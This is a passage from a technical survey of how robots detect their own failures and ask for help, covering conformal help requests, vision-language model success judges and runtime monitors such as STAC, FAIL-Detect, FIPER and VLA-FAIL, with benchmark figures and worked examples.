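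*A Survey of Language-Based Communication in Robotics* (2024) distinguishes robots that describe a problem and ask for instructions from those that identify the ambiguity and offer choices. The survey considers the second approach more sophisticated and warns that too many requests overload the person. But when a robot cannot open a door, offering choices does not help, and a plain report is more useful to the user.

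Some newer systems learn to ask clarifying questions. *Ask-to-Clarify* (2025) describes a robot that uses a vision-language model to detect ambiguous instructions and question the user over several turns. A separate network then generates the movements. The researchers tested the robot on 11 real-world tasks. Earlier systems that asked such questions could choose only among simple commands such as "move right". One of them, AskToAct, learned from instructions with details removed and from a large collection of clarifying dialogues, according to *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025).

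Training a model to ask questions can easily make it ask too many. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Ask* (2025), which concerns questions about pictures and not robots, uses two stages of training to prevent this. The model first learns from a mixture of ambiguous and clear questions, then from pairs of replies in which one is marked as better. The better reply asks for clarification if the question is ambiguous and answers it if it is clear. For clear questions, the worse reply is an unnecessary question beginning with words such as "Are you referring to". This kind of training does not by itself let the user set an error rate.

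These methods mainly teach a model to notice gaps in the instruction. Recognizing its own inability is a different skill, and the models Pathak and Krishna tested were poor at it. The tests included "cannot be determined" as a possible diagnosis. In three of the six combinations of model and failure type examined, moving this option from the end of the list to the beginning cut its use from 78–100 percent of cases to 0–6 percent. KnowNo's "an option not listed here" could suffer from a similar bias, although KnowNo shuffles the order of the options.

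The questions in these tests were also poorly targeted. Two models that Pathak and Krishna studied closely never asked "What went wrong?", even after saying that they could not determine the cause. They mostly asked the person to confirm the cause they already favoured.

### Why a limited guarantee can still be useful

Defenders of conformal help requests can reply that the guarantee's assumptions are explicit and that it holds even if the model's confidence scores are poor, whereas raw confidence comes with no such guarantee. In Pathak and Krishna's tests, Qwen2.5-VL gave its confidence as 50 out of 100 on every grasping failure. Cosmos-Reason2 gave 100 every time, even when its answer was that it could not determine the cause. A rule to ask for help whenever confidence is below 80 would make Qwen2.5-VL ask on all of these failures and Cosmos-Reason2 on none.

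Developers can also check whether a conformal cut-off still works by collecting new cases and having a person mark the correct option in each. With 100 cases and a target of 85 percent, the robot's lists should omit the correct option in about 15. If they omit it in 23 or more, which would happen by chance only about 2 percent of the time, the conditions have probably changed, and the developers can calculate a new cut-off from recent examples.

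They could measure direct prediction's success rate in the same way, and it was higher in Liang and colleagues' tests. But if the rate were too low, they would have no cut-off to adjust and would have to change the prompt, the examples or the model and test again.

The check works only if the 100 cases include some in which the robot did not ask for help. Developers get an answer whenever the robot asks, but someone has to inspect the result when it acts alone. If they recalibrate only on cases where the robot asked, they leave out the failures that happened when it didn't.

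## Vision-language models as judges of success and explainers of failure, 2023 to 2026

Checking every autonomous run by hand would use up most of the time a robot saves, so developers increasingly give the job to a second model. This model receives the camera images and the instruction, and judges whether the task succeeded, how far the robot got or what went wrong. ThriftyDAgger had to train its risk score on runs by the robot it monitored. The second model needs no access to the robot's policy, so it could in principle check many robots.

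### Asking whether the task has succeeded

In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) gave Flamingo, a VLM from DeepMind, eight frames from about seven seconds of video and asked whether the robot had completed the task. The model had to answer yes or no.

Flamingo's answers were close to guessing until the researchers trained it further. One test used 101,789 recordings of a robot arm putting gears of three sizes into a basket or taking them out. People had marked the frames in which each task was complete. The researchers counted a run as a success if Flamingo answered "no" for the first clip and "yes" for the last. They compared it with six small image networks, one for each task, that a robotics team had tuned for this job.

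Each score is a balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures that a judge recognizes (a monitor's detection rate) and the share of successes that it recognizes (100 percent minus the false-alarm rate). Guessing gives 50 percent. The monitor with a detection rate of 80 percent and a false-alarm rate of 10 percent would score 85 percent.

| Test | Task | One network per task | Flamingo |
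|---|---|---|---|
| Same camera as in training | Insert | 98–99% | 94–96% |
| | Remove | 97–99% | 82–87% |
| Different camera | Insert | 51–78% | 90–91% |
| | Remove | 54–86% | 76–79% |
| Extra objects in the basket | Insert | 72–89% | 91–96% |
| | Remove | 92–94% | 82–85% |

The scores in the first two rows are inflated for both methods because that test set included all the training recordings. The results with a moved camera are more useful. Accuracy fell to near guessing for three of the six small networks, while Flamingo lost less than eight points on any task. Du and colleagues suggest that Flamingo was less affected because it had already learned from a wide variety of images and text.

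Flamingo did much worse on tasks it had not been trained on. In a simulated house, its balanced accuracy on new tasks was 59 percent, against 50 percent for a model designed for that house. People scored only about 88 percent because they did not always agree on what counted as success. On videos of people doing chores, Flamingo scored 99 percent on the training clips but only 62 percent on new ones.

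### Turning a recording into text

A yes or no does not tell a helper what to do. Liu, Bahety and Song (2023), in *REFLECT*, had a language model explain the failure as well. The model, GPT-4, did not receive images. Other software first converted the recording into text:

1. An object detector and a depth camera locate the objects in three dimensions, and simple rules turn their positions into phrases. An apple is "inside" a bowl, for example, if more than half of its points lie within the bowl's outline. An audio model labels sounds such as running water.
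2. The program keeps only the moments at which these descriptions change, a sound starts or stops, or a step of the plan ends.
3. GPT-4 goes through the steps of the plan and answers whether each one achieved its goal. At the first "no", it receives the list of events up to that moment and explains the failure. If every step worked but the task still failed, it looks for an error in the plan.

In one example, a robot that had to boil water dropped the full pot 36 seconds into the run but carried on to the stove. The check found the gripper empty at 44 seconds, and GPT-4 used the earlier entry "something drops" to trace the failure to the moment the pot fell. In another, the robot put the pot on the fourth burner and lit the second. Each step had worked, so GPT-4 looked for an error in the plan and found the mismatch.

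The system analyzes a finished recording, so it cannot prevent failures such as a falling pot. Its explanation is meant for a person debugging the robot or for a language-model planner that tries to complete the task afterwards.

REFLECT tested GPT-4's explanations of robot failures on RoboFail, a set of 100 failures in a simulated home and 30 in a toy kitchen with a real arm controlled by a person. Graders judged whether each explanation was correct and informative. The published percentages imply that 43 of the simulated failures were execution errors, such as a dropped pot, and 57 were planning errors. GPT-4 correctly explained 38 of the execution errors and 48 of the planning errors. With the real arm, it explained 11 of 16 execution errors and 11 of 14 planning errors. The simulator supplied the true identity and state of every object, while the real system had to work them out from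 its sensors and made mistakes.

The planner completed 80 of the 100 simulated tasks when it received the explanations and 50 when it did not. For instance, when a cup was blocking the coffee machine, the planner moved the cup first if it had an explanation and repeated the original plan if it did not.

RoboFail contains only failures, so these results do not show how often the system would report a failure in a successful run. That rate also matters if a robot uses the system to decide when to call a person.

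### Training on failures made to order

Few robot recordings show failures, and fewer come with a reliable statement of the cause. Developers can get both by spoiling successful runs on purpose. Duan, Pumacay and colleagues (2024), in *AHA*, built a program that did this in a simulator for 79 tasks. They defined seven kinds of failure:

- the gripper does not close on the object
- the object slips out
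- the arm moves to the wrong place
- the gripper rotates by the wrong angle
- the gripper does not rotate at all
- the robot does the steps in the wrong order
- the robot picks the wrong object

For example, the program made an object slip by opening the gripper shortly after it closed. Because the program caused each failure, it could also write the correct explanation. This produced about 49,000 image-question pairs, which the researchers mixed with general questions about pictures so that the model would not lose its other abilities.

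AHA receives a single picture made up of many smaller ones. Each row is a camera and each column a key moment, with blanks for moments that have not happened yet. The model answers whether the current step succeeded and, if not, gives the reason in a sentence. The researchers compared its yes-or-no answers with those of GPT-4o, which also had a version with five worked examples in its prompt:

| Test set | AHA | GPT-4o | GPT-4o with examples |
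|---|---|---|---|
| Ten new tasks in the same simulator | 70% | 50% | 61% |
| Four tasks in a different simulator | 100% | 69% | 97% |
| Real robot failures from RoboFail | 64% | 55% | 57% |

These accuracies don't separate missed failures from false alarms. LLaVA, the model AHA is based on, scored 0 percent on the real robot set before the extra training. Guessing is very unlikely to produce that score, but a model that judged every failure a success would get it.

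Three other systems used AHA's output. In the first, a language model wrote reward functions for training simulated robots, and the success rate was about 22 points higher with AHA's comments on failed runs than with GPT-4o's. In the second, a planning system, AHA's feedback led to success in about 11 more of 30 runs than GPT-4o's. In the third, AHA replaced GPT-4V as the check on each step, and the gain was only 5 percent over 100 runs, which chance could explain.

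To get failures closer to those of real robots, Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Guardian*, altered recordings from a real robot as well as simulated ones. They had VLMs write step-by-step reasoning for each case, producing about 36,000 training examples. When added to a robot with a language-model planner, the resulting detector raised the robot's success rate in simulation and in the real world.

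*Self-Refining Vision Language Model for Robotic Failure Detection and Reasoning* (2026) uses recordings of a warehouse robot moving mixed goods between containers. Its detector, ARMOR, has one component that classifies each run as a success or failure and another that writes the explanation. *Diagnose, Correct, and Learn from Manipulation Failures via Visual Symbols* (2025) presents a set of questions about what went wrong in real recordings and why. It also notes that current VLAs do not follow instructions reliably enough to make good use of written corrections.

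*FailureGen* (2026) generates new failure videos instead of editing the robot's movements. It uses a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will look as the robot moves. Training on these videos improved recognition of real failures in two-armed industrial work and in part of the *Visual Symbols* question set.

### Learning progress from pairs of videos

A judge that estimates progress can react before a run ends. To train one, developers can label a successful recording automatically. If it has T frames, the progress at frame t is

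p(t) = t ÷ T

so halfway through the recording, the robot is taken to be halfway through the task. This formula does not work for failures. If the arm lifts the bowl, drops it and then hovers over the counter, the last frame is clearly not 100 percent, but a person would have to decide what it is.

*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) got around this problem by also training a VLM on comparisons, since a successful run can be ranked above a failed one without giving the failed run a score. The model receives two videos with one instruction and outputs a probability, P, that the first does the task better. The training penalty is −log P if the first video is better and −log(1 − P) if it is not. For example, when P = 0.9, the penalty is 0.11 if the model is right and 2.3 if it is wrong.

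The researchers made video pairs in three ways that needed no further work from people. They paired successful runs of a task with failed ones, and runs of the requested task with runs of a different one. They also played part of a successful video backwards, so that the robot seemed to undo its work. Every video had eight frames so that a model could not judge runs by length alone, the shortcut that gave Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues' elapsed-time monitor a perfect score.

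The training set contained more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot and from people. The researchers tested the model on 976 recordings they had made at three institutions, checking whether it ranked successful, partly successful and failed runs in the right order. Ignoring ties, a model trained only on progress ordered about 66 percent of pairs correctly. Training on comparisons as well raised this to 77 percent, and including failed runs in the comparisons raised it to 82 percent.

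Developers mainly use Robometer's scores as rewards for training policies, but the scores can also reveal a failure during a run. When a marker slipped out of the gripper in one test, the estimated progress dropped sharply. The researchers tested failure detection on 100 runs by a real robot arm, 70 of them failures. About half of the failures were drops, spills and other errors the robot could not undo, and in the rest it stalled or stopped too soon. Robometer, which had not been trained on these tasks, raised an alarm when its progress estimates were inconsistent over time.

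Its average F1 score was 0.81, against 0.74 for RoboReward, another VLM trained to grade robot videos, and 0.33 for the general-purpose GPT-5 mini. Averages for individual tasks ranged from 0.58 for folding a towel to 0.94 for moving a banana.

F1 normally combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures detected. By that definition, a monitor that raised an alarm in all 100 runs would score 0.82, slightly more than Robometer. But VLAC, which often flagged good runs, scored only 0.16, so the paper seems to define F1 differently, perhaps by treating success as the outcome to detect. The scores are useful for ranking the methods, but a developer cannot use them to work out how many failures Robometer would miss.

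### One test for many judges

Most developers of failure detectors test them on their own recordings, which cover one kind of robot and one way of producing failures. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) combines 2,197 attempts from 14 public collections, 12 of them from real robots. Three quarters of the failures were neither staged nor created by editing a recording. The researchers kept the original labels but inspected about a quarter of the recordings and replaced any whose labels were wrong or ambiguous, so some errors may remain in the rest.

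They asked 13 models whether each attempt had succeeded. The table gives the average balanced accuracy, with every collection counting equally:

| Kind of model | Scores |
|---|---|
| General-purpose | Gemini 3 Flash 0.77, Gemma 4 (31B) 0.75, GPT-4o 0.69, Qwen3-VL 0.69 (8B), 0.65 (4B) and 0.53 (2B) |
| Trained for robot work | Hy-Embodied 0.61 (version 1.0) and 0.54 (version 0.5) |
| Trained to detect robot failures | Guardian 0.63, RoboReward 0.62, ViFailback 0.59, RoboFAC 0.51, FailSense 0.50 |

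Every specialist scored below every general-purpose model except the smallest. The five specialists that the researchers could compare with their base models all did worse than those models, so size is not the whole reason. Navasardyan and colleagues point out that staged or edited failures can contain traces of how they were made. A detector may learn to recognize these traces, which are missing when a robot fails on its own.

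Results from a single collection of recordings can also make a general-purpose model look more reliable than it is. WorldGym, a system for testing robot policies in generated video, relied on GPT-4o's judgements after the model reached a balanced accuracy of 0.89 on one robot's recordings, but GPT-4o scored 0.69 on FailBench. The two commercial models tested on FailBench date from 2024 and 2025, so a current one may do better than 0.77.

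Two judges with the same balanced accuracy of 0.77 can make quite different errors. In the 100 bowl runs with 20 failures, a judge that detects 65 percent of failures and raises false alarms in 11 percent of successes would miss seven failures and interrupt about nine good runs. A judge that detects 90 percent of failures and raises false alarms in 36 percent of successes would miss only two failures but interrupt about 29 good runs.

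### Contact, small details and a bias towards success

In FailBench, the judges' accuracy depended more on the type of evidence than on the type of robot. They did very well when the outcome depended on which object had moved, but were close to guessing when it depended on whether two things had touched. No model scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks with a lot of contact. A peg that stops just short of its hole looks much like one that has gone in, especially on video from a single fixed camera, which is all that most of the collections had. FailBench does not score depth errors separately, so it cannot show how many of these mistakes a second camera or a depth sensor would prevent.

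Robometer has the same weakness. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues acknowledge that it has no direct information about contact forces or grasp stability, so it may not detect a loosening grip until the object visibly moves.

Navasardyan and colleagues tested whether judges made errors because the decisive detail was too small. They located the part of the image that showed whether the task had succeeded and cropped the video to it. This raised the best judge's score by about two points without further training. The small gain suggests that most of its errors had other causes.

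Objects can also be hidden from the camera, such as a burner under a pot. When Liu and colleagues removed sound from REFLECT's summaries, the system correctly explained eight of 16 execution errors on the real arm, down from 11. The difference is only three cases, but the pot's fall at 36 seconds in simulation shows how sound could help.

When the evidence was ambiguous, the judges in FailBench tended to answer "success". Navasardyan and colleagues found this by analysing the reasoning the models wrote before answering. Having the models reason for longer did not correct this bias, and wrong answers tended to come with longer reasoning than right ones. Two of the specialists, though, answered "failure" almost every time.

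A bias towards success leaves failures unreported when a robot relies on the judge to call a person. It also misleads anyone who uses the judge to check whether a conformal cut-off still works, because the robot will seem to meet its target when it does not.

### Plausible explanations that are wrong

A judge may correctly detect a failure but explain it wrongly. On the real arm, REFLECT gave the right time for 15 of the 16 execution errors but a correct and informative explanation for only 11.

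People graded those explanations, but much larger test sets need an automatic score. Duan and colleagues scored AHA partly with ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two sentences share in the same order. Suppose the true cause is "the gripper rotated with an incorrect roll angle" and the model writes "the gripper rotated with an incorrect yaw angle". Seven of the eight words match, so the score is 0.875, although a person who followed the explanation would adjust the wrong angle. AHA averaged 0.28 on the real robot failures and 0.60 on its best test set.

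Another language model, Claude 3 Sonnet, also compared the meaning of the two sentences. On that measure, AHA scored 0.47 on the real failures and GPT-4o scored 0.44, but GPT-4o was slightly ahead on the largest test set, with 0.78 against 0.77. AHA had a much larger lead on ROUGE-L, with 0.45 against 0.25, probably in part because it had learned the wording of the answers.

Duan and colleagues acknowledge that AHA's explanations also stay close to the seven kinds of failure in its training data. If a bowl slips because it is wet, the explanation may be only that the gripper lost hold of it, and a helper who tightened the grip could break the bowl. Pathak and Krishna's tests on dropped objects give little reason to expect a camera-based judge to identify the underlying cause.

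Comparisons between explanation systems can also be unfair. *I Can Tell What I am Doing* (2024) describes RONAR, a system that narrates what a robot is doing, and compares it with REFLECT on how accurately each identifies the time and cause of failures. The robot had no microphone, so REFLECT had to work without sound.

A judge's explanation of a failure may be correct without being the reason for its verdict. In ARMOR, separate components classify a run and write the explanation, so the explanation could describe a missed grasp when the classification was based on something else. Comparing the explanation with the true cause of the failure would not reveal this. One test would be to edit the missed grasp out of the video and see whether the verdict changed.

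Most of the evidence that explanations help concerns explanations given to other programs, such as REFLECT's planner. Liu and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Das, Banerjee and Chernova as showing that good explanations help non-experts understand a failure and assist the robot. Similarly, people in the furniture experiment made fewer errors when the robots' requests were specific, but those robots based their requests on conditions that motion-capture cameras had checked. A helper who trusts a VLM's fluent but false explanation might do worse than one who hears only "Please help me" and looks at the scene.

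### What an outside judge costs

The main argument for an outside judge is that developers can use it with a new robot or policy without collecting failures first. Robometer did reasonably well when used this way, and its judgements do not depend on the policy's confidence, which may stay high after a failure such as a bowl falling.

One drawback of VLM judges is that they are slow. Du and colleagues found that a large VLM needed so much computation that it was hard to check a robot while it worked. Bhardwaj and colleagues measured about 550 milliseconds for each reading from Robometer on a workstation graphics card, compared with 0.026 milliseconds for a simple probe of the policy's activations. An arm moving at half a metre per second travels about 27 centimetres while Robometer produces one reading. This delay matters little for a check at the end of a step, but a glass can fall before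 the reading is ready.

The judge may also miss the same failures as the policy. Developers usually build VLAs from VLMs, and the policy and the judge may rely on the same camera. If neither can tell that a peg has stopped short of full insertion, the policy will move on and the judge will report success. The robot most needs the judge to catch failures that the policy overlooks, but an average score does not show whether it does.

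One compromise is to use a VLM only for the judgements it makes well. Sentinel, a 2024 monitor, uses a VLM to look for runs that have stopped making progress and a statistical check on the policy's movements to catch erratic behaviour.

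## Detecting failure from successful runs alone, 2024 to 2026

Sentinel monitors policies that are harder to check than ThriftyDAgger's, where each network in the ensemble proposed one movement per state. Many newer policies use diffusion or flow matching, which take several steps to turn random numbers into an action chunk, so the same policy can produce different chunks for the same scene.

This variety is useful because people demonstrate tasks in different ways. A robot that has to carry a bowl past a cup can go left or right, and a policy that has learned from both kinds of demonstration may produce either. But it upsets a monitor that treats a spread of proposals as doubt. Suppose a policy generates ten movements for the same scene, with these invented sideways positions in centimetres:

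| Scene | Ten sampled positions | Variance | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, go left or right of the cup | five at −10, five at +10 | 100 | 1.0 bit |
| Unfamiliar, no clear plan | −4.5, −3.5, −2.5 and so on up to 4.5 | 8.25 | 3.3 bits |

The variance is much higher in the familiar scene, where every movement is correct. Entropy, which measures how evenly the samples spread over many small intervals (here one centimetre wide), is higher in the unfamiliar scene. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) uses entropy for this reason.

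Developers also wanted monitors that need no recorded failures. Causing failures on purpose can damage the robot and its surroundings, and the recorded failures are unlikely to cover every kind. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) shows one policy failing in six ways to put a square on a peg, such as dropping the square or leaving it tilted. A monitor trained on some of these failures might miss the others. Successful runs are easier to collect because developers already test a policy before deploying it. A monitor can learn what these runs have in common and flag departures from it.

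### Erratic failures and stalled ones

The movement check in Sentinel, called STAC, measures whether the policy's successive plans agree. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, describe these steps:

1. The policy predicts a chunk of 16 movements. The robot executes the first four or eight, and the policy then predicts 16 more, so the two chunks overlap for 12 or eight steps.
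2. At each prediction, the policy generates a batch of 32 or 256 chunks instead of one.
3. STAC calculates a statistical distance between the two batches over the overlapping steps. If both contain the same mixture of movements, such as half to the left and half to the right, the distance is close to zero.
4. It adds each distance to a running total and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold, the 95th percentile of the totals from complete successful runs.

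STAC can catch a robot that jitters between two plans, but not one that smoothly carries out the wrong plan. In one of the simulated tasks, two robots had to cover an object with a cloth but tended to release the cloth before reaching the object. Successive action chunks were consistent, so STAC detected only 12 percent of failures.

Sentinel therefore also sends a VLM the video of the run so far, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit. The VLM writes its own questions about the video, answers them and concludes "ok" or "failure". GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to respond, which matters less for a stalled robot than for one about to hit something. When the researchers gave GPT-4o only the latest image instead of the video in a box-closing task, it judged every successful run a failure, partly because it could not tell that the lids had been open and were now closed.

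Sentinel raises an alarm if either check does. Each pair of figures below gives the detection rate and then the false-alarm rate:

| Task | STAC | VLM | Both | Average alarm time, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a box in simulation, mostly erratic failures | 99%, 6% | 77%, 9% | 100%, 13% | 14.3 s of 24 s |
| Closing a box in simulation, mostly stalled runs | 65%, 3% | 88%, 11% | 96%, 14% | 12.2 s of 24 s |
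| Covering an object in simulation | 12%, 7% | 85%, 7% | 88%, 11% | 8.7 s of 13 s |
| Pushing a chair under a table, real robot | 80%, 10% | 90%, 0% | 100%, 10% | 9.6 s |

The alarm times for the simulated tasks come from runs in which the researchers changed the objects' size or position. They set the thresholds using 50 successful runs for each simulated task and ten for the chair. The chair test had only ten failures, so detecting all of them is consistent with a true detection rate as low as 74 percent.

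The VLM figures are also somewhat optimistic because they come from the model that did best on each task. GPT-4o worked well on the box task but raised false alarms in 95 percent of successful runs on the cloth task. For the cloth, the researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and took a majority vote over three versions of the prompt. Newer models may not need such adjustments.

### A threshold that changes during the run

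STAC's alarms come late because it uses a running total. It raises an alarm only after a run has accumulated more disagreement than about 95 percent of successful runs did over their full length, which can take longer than a successful run lasts. When Xu and colleagues tested STAC on the square-and-peg task, successful runs took 151 steps on average and STAC's alarms came at step 352. Römer and colleagues found that monitors with running totals detect failures mainly because failed runs are longer, which is also how the elapsed-time monitor detected them.

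Xu and colleagues' system, FAIL-Detect, uses only the latest score. They compared several kinds, and the most consistent was one that measures how unlikely the current observation is:

1. Developers train a flow-matching network to turn observations from successful demonstrations into random noise with a standard distribution. Each observation combines image features with the positions of the robot's joints.
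2. During a run, the network converts the new observation in one pass.
3. The program squares the resulting numbers and adds them up. A familiar observation should give numbers typical of the noise, while an unfamiliar one should give larger ones.

For example, if an observation had only two numbers and the network turned them into 0.5 and −1.2, the score would be 1.69. If it turned them into 3 and −4, the score would be 25.

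The normal score can change during a task. It may be low while the arm crosses the counter and higher when the gripper reaches the peg, so one limit could be too loose for the first stage or too strict for the second. FAIL-Detect calculates a threshold for each moment:

1. It divides the successful runs into two groups.
2. From the first group, it calculates the average score μ(t) at each moment t and a measure s(t) of how far ordinary runs stray from that average.
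3. For each run in the second group, it finds the largest value of (score − μ(t)) ÷ s(t) at any moment.
4. It takes the conformal quantile of these largest values, h, and sets the threshold at

threshold(t) = μ(t) + h × s(t)

Suppose h is 2.5, and the average score is 20 and s is 2 while the arm crosses the counter. The threshold there is 25. If the average is 50 and s is 10 at the peg, the threshold is 75. A score of 40 would trigger an alarm over the counter but not at the peg. Step 3 keeps only one value per run, so each run counts as a single example, as in KnowNo's calibration, and the permitted error applies to the entire run.

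The researchers tested FAIL-Detect on four simulated tasks, including passing a hammer from one arm to another. With flow-matching policies, they used 1,000 runs per task in normal conditions and 2,000 in which they moved the camera by 10 centimetres partway through. They also had a pair of real arms fold a towel and clean up a spill, with 20 or 50 runs in each setting. Balanced accuracy for the best score in each setting averaged about 76 percent in simulation and 74 percent on the real arms. A developer who had to choose one score in advance would probably do somewhat worse.

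The flow-matching score took at most 0.04 seconds per reading. STAC with 256 chunks took 1.45 seconds, which was too slow for the real arms. The flow-matching score's alarms generally came before a successful run would have ended. Giving STAC a time-varying threshold moved its average alarm in the peg task from step 352 to step 119 but made it much less accurate on the hammer task with the moved camera.

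On the real robot, unfamiliar conditions caused many false alarms. Xu and colleagues started one task with a crumpled towel and an unfamiliar spatula beside it, and another with a green towel when the training data contained only white and grey ones. With thresholds set on normal runs, some of the scores flagged almost every run, including successful ones. Recalibrating on successful runs in the new conditions helped, but a robot in a home would first have to complete such runs. They suggest that some of the successful runs in the new conditions were slow or jerky enough to count as failures.

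### Requiring two warning signs

FAIL-Detect's flow-matching score takes no account of the movements that the policy generates, so it can raise an alarm over a new tablecloth even if the policy ignores it. The monitor that Römer and colleagues built, FIPER, raises an alarm only if the scene is unfamiliar and the movements are uncertain:

1. It measures novelty with two small networks that receive the policy's own encoding of the observation. One has random, fixed settings, and the other learns to copy its outputs on successful runs. In an unfamiliar scene the copy tends to be poor, and the distance between the two outputs is the novelty score.
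2. It measures uncertainty by having the policy generate a batch of chunks. For each future step, it sorts the proposed gripper positions into intervals and calculates their entropy, then adds up the entropies of all the steps.
3. It adds up each score over a short window of recent predictions, so that one odd reading matters less.
4. It raises an alarm when both sums are above their thresholds.

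The researchers tested it on three simulated tasks, with 50 successful runs each for training and calibration, and on two real tasks, with ten each. They changed objects' sizes, shapes or starting positions to cause failures. Detection times are given as shares of the time limit, averaged over detected failures only.

| Task | Balanced accuracy | Detection time |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks into boxes, simulated | 66% | 0.32 |
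| Stacking three blocks, simulated | 73% | 0.28 |
| Pushing a T-shaped block into place, simulated | 71% | 0.32 |
| Folding a rope into a pretzel, real | 85% | 0.33 |
| Pushing a chair under a table, real | 96% | 0.27 |
| Average | 78% | 0.30 |

On average, STAC reached 68 percent with a detection time of 0.42, and FAIL-Detect's flow-matching score reached 69 percent with a detection time of 0.35. FIPER's lead may be smaller on new tasks, because the researchers tuned each method's window length and threshold type for the best average result on these same five tasks.

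Requiring both signs reduces false alarms but delays some warnings. With the same type of threshold, FIPER, which requires both, detected 91 percent of failures and raised false alarms in 35 percent of successful runs. When either sign was enough, the monitor detected every failure but flagged 95 percent of successful runs. Römer and colleagues suggest accepting either sign, with a stricter threshold, when a failure could injure someone.

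The two signs also differ in how well they work on new tasks. In simulated tests by Bhardwaj and colleagues, the AUROC of FIPER's novelty score fell from 0.87 on training tasks to 0.66 on new ones, while that of its entropy score rose from 0.79 to 0.84.

### Checking a plan the robot has already made

STAC and FIPER have the policy generate many chunks at each prediction, which takes a lot of computation when the policy is a large VLA. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, compare only the chunks that the robot needs anyway. When the policy makes a new prediction, part of the previous chunk is still unexecuted, and the new chunk covers the same moments. The score in each direction of movement is

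average gap between the two plans ÷ distance the new plan covers

The calculation covers only the overlapping steps. Suppose the overlap is four steps and the plans give the gripper's position in centimetres:

| Situation | Rest of the old plan | New plan | Average gap | Distance covered | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing the counter, normal | 10, 12, 14, 16 | 10, 13, 15, 17 | 0.75 | 7 | 0.11 |
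| Crossing the counter, plan reverses | 10, 12, 14, 16 | 10, 8, 6, 4 | 6 | 6 | 1.00 |
| Lowering a ring onto a peg | 10, 10.2, 10.4, 10.6 | 10.75, 10.95, 11.15, 11.35 | 0.75 | 0.6 | 1.25 |

The first and third situations have the same average gap, but the gap matters more beside the peg, where the movement is slow and precise. Dividing the gap by the distance the arm moves accounts for this. A minimum distance keeps the score from becoming very large when the arm is almost still.

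A good policy sometimes changes its plan, so the monitor smooths the score to make a single change unlikely to trigger the alarm. Each new value is 90 percent of the previous value plus 10 percent of the latest reading. If the smoothed score is 0.10 and the plan reverses once, with a reading of 1.00, the score rises to 0.19. After five such readings in a row it reaches 0.47, so persistent disagreement still triggers the alarm.

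Agia and colleagues had tried a simpler method that compared one executed chunk with the closest chunk in the next batch, but it raised false alarms in 73 percent of successful runs with boxes of unfamiliar sizes. Seligmann and colleagues argue that comparing batches can show a large change when nothing is wrong. Before the robot reaches the cup, half of the sampled chunks may go left and half right, but once it has started left, they may all go left. STAC then measures a large change between the batches, even though the executed chunk is consistent with the next one.

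The monitor's other score detects unfamiliar states from the last-layer features, the numbers that the VLA's final layer converts into movements. Developers run the training data through the finished model once and, for each step of the chunk, record the average of these features and how they vary together. During a run, the monitor calculates how far the current features are from the average, relative to their usual variation. For example, a feature that is off by 0.3 adds (0.3 ÷ 0.1)², or 9, to the score if it usually varies by 0.1, but only about 0.02 if it usually varies by 2. The full calculation also accounts for the links between features. Because a VLA's random starting numbers affect the features too, the monitor always uses the same ones for this measurement.

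VLA-FAIL raises an alarm if either score passes its threshold. Seligmann and colleagues tested it with two VLAs, X-VLA and the larger π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence. Each VLA did about 80 runs on each of six real tasks, including stacking blocks, opening drawers and arranging cups. The researchers measured the area under the curve that plots the share of correct alarms against the detection rate. A perfect monitor scores 1, and guessing scores about the share of runs that failed, so results for the two VLAs are not directly comparable. The averages over the six tasks, calculated from the published figures, are:

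| Monitor | X-VLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| STAC | 0.48 | 0.78 |
| FIPER's entropy score | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| Chunk consistency alone | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| Last-layer distance alone | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| VLA-FAIL (both) | 0.94 | 0.77 |

Seligmann and colleagues say that only the combination does well on nearly all tasks, but chunk consistency alone had a slightly higher average than the combination with X-VLA and a clearly higher one with π0.5. STAC may have done worse in these tests than in Sentinel because it used 32 chunks per batch, whereas Agia and colleagues used 256 for tasks with many valid movements. In LIBERO-Plus, a large simulated test, STAC did better than chunk consistency with X-VLA but much worse with π0.5.

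To measure detection speed, the researchers averaged detection time over different thresholds, counting a missed failure as an alarm at the end of the run. VLA-FAIL's average detection time was 0.19 of the run with X-VLA and 0.31 with π0.5. The last-layer distance often gave the earlier warning. Monitoring added 3 milliseconds to the 136 that X-VLA takes per prediction, and 1 millisecond to the 77 that π0.5 takes.

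VLA-FAIL still misses failures in which both the features and the movements look normal, such as when a robot ignores its instruction or confidently stops. Seligmann and colleagues suggest adding a VLM, as Sentinel does.

### A bound on false alarms only

The conformal thresholds in these monitors come from successful runs, so they can limit only the false-alarm rate. If δ is the permitted rate,

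P(alarm at any moment, given a successful run) ≤ δ

For the 80 successful bowl runs, δ = 0.05 means at most four false alarms on average. This bound does not limit how many of the 20 failures the monitor misses, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would also satisfy it. Agia et al. and Römer et al. both acknowledge that their guarantees do not cover missed failures.

The results for FIPER show how much the choice of threshold matters. The researchers averaged them over permitted rates from 1 to 10 percent:

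| Threshold | Proven bound on false alarms | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Detection time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-varying conformal band | Yes | 72% | 16% | 0.47 |
| One conformal limit for the whole run | Yes | 59% | 13% | 0.45 |
| Separate quantile at each moment | No | 91% | 35% | 0.30 |

FIPER's best overall results, including those for the five tasks above, come from the threshold in the last row, which has no guarantee. It uses a separate quantile for each moment, which limits false alarms at that moment but not over a whole run, because the score can cross the threshold at many moments. The two thresholds with a proven bound missed 28 and 41 percent of failures.

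Even these two had false-alarm rates above 10 percent. The bound applies to new runs that resemble the calibration runs, but the tests included successful runs with unfamiliar objects. The proof also requires separate runs for training the novelty network and setting the thresholds, but Römer and colleagues used the same runs for both to reduce data collection.

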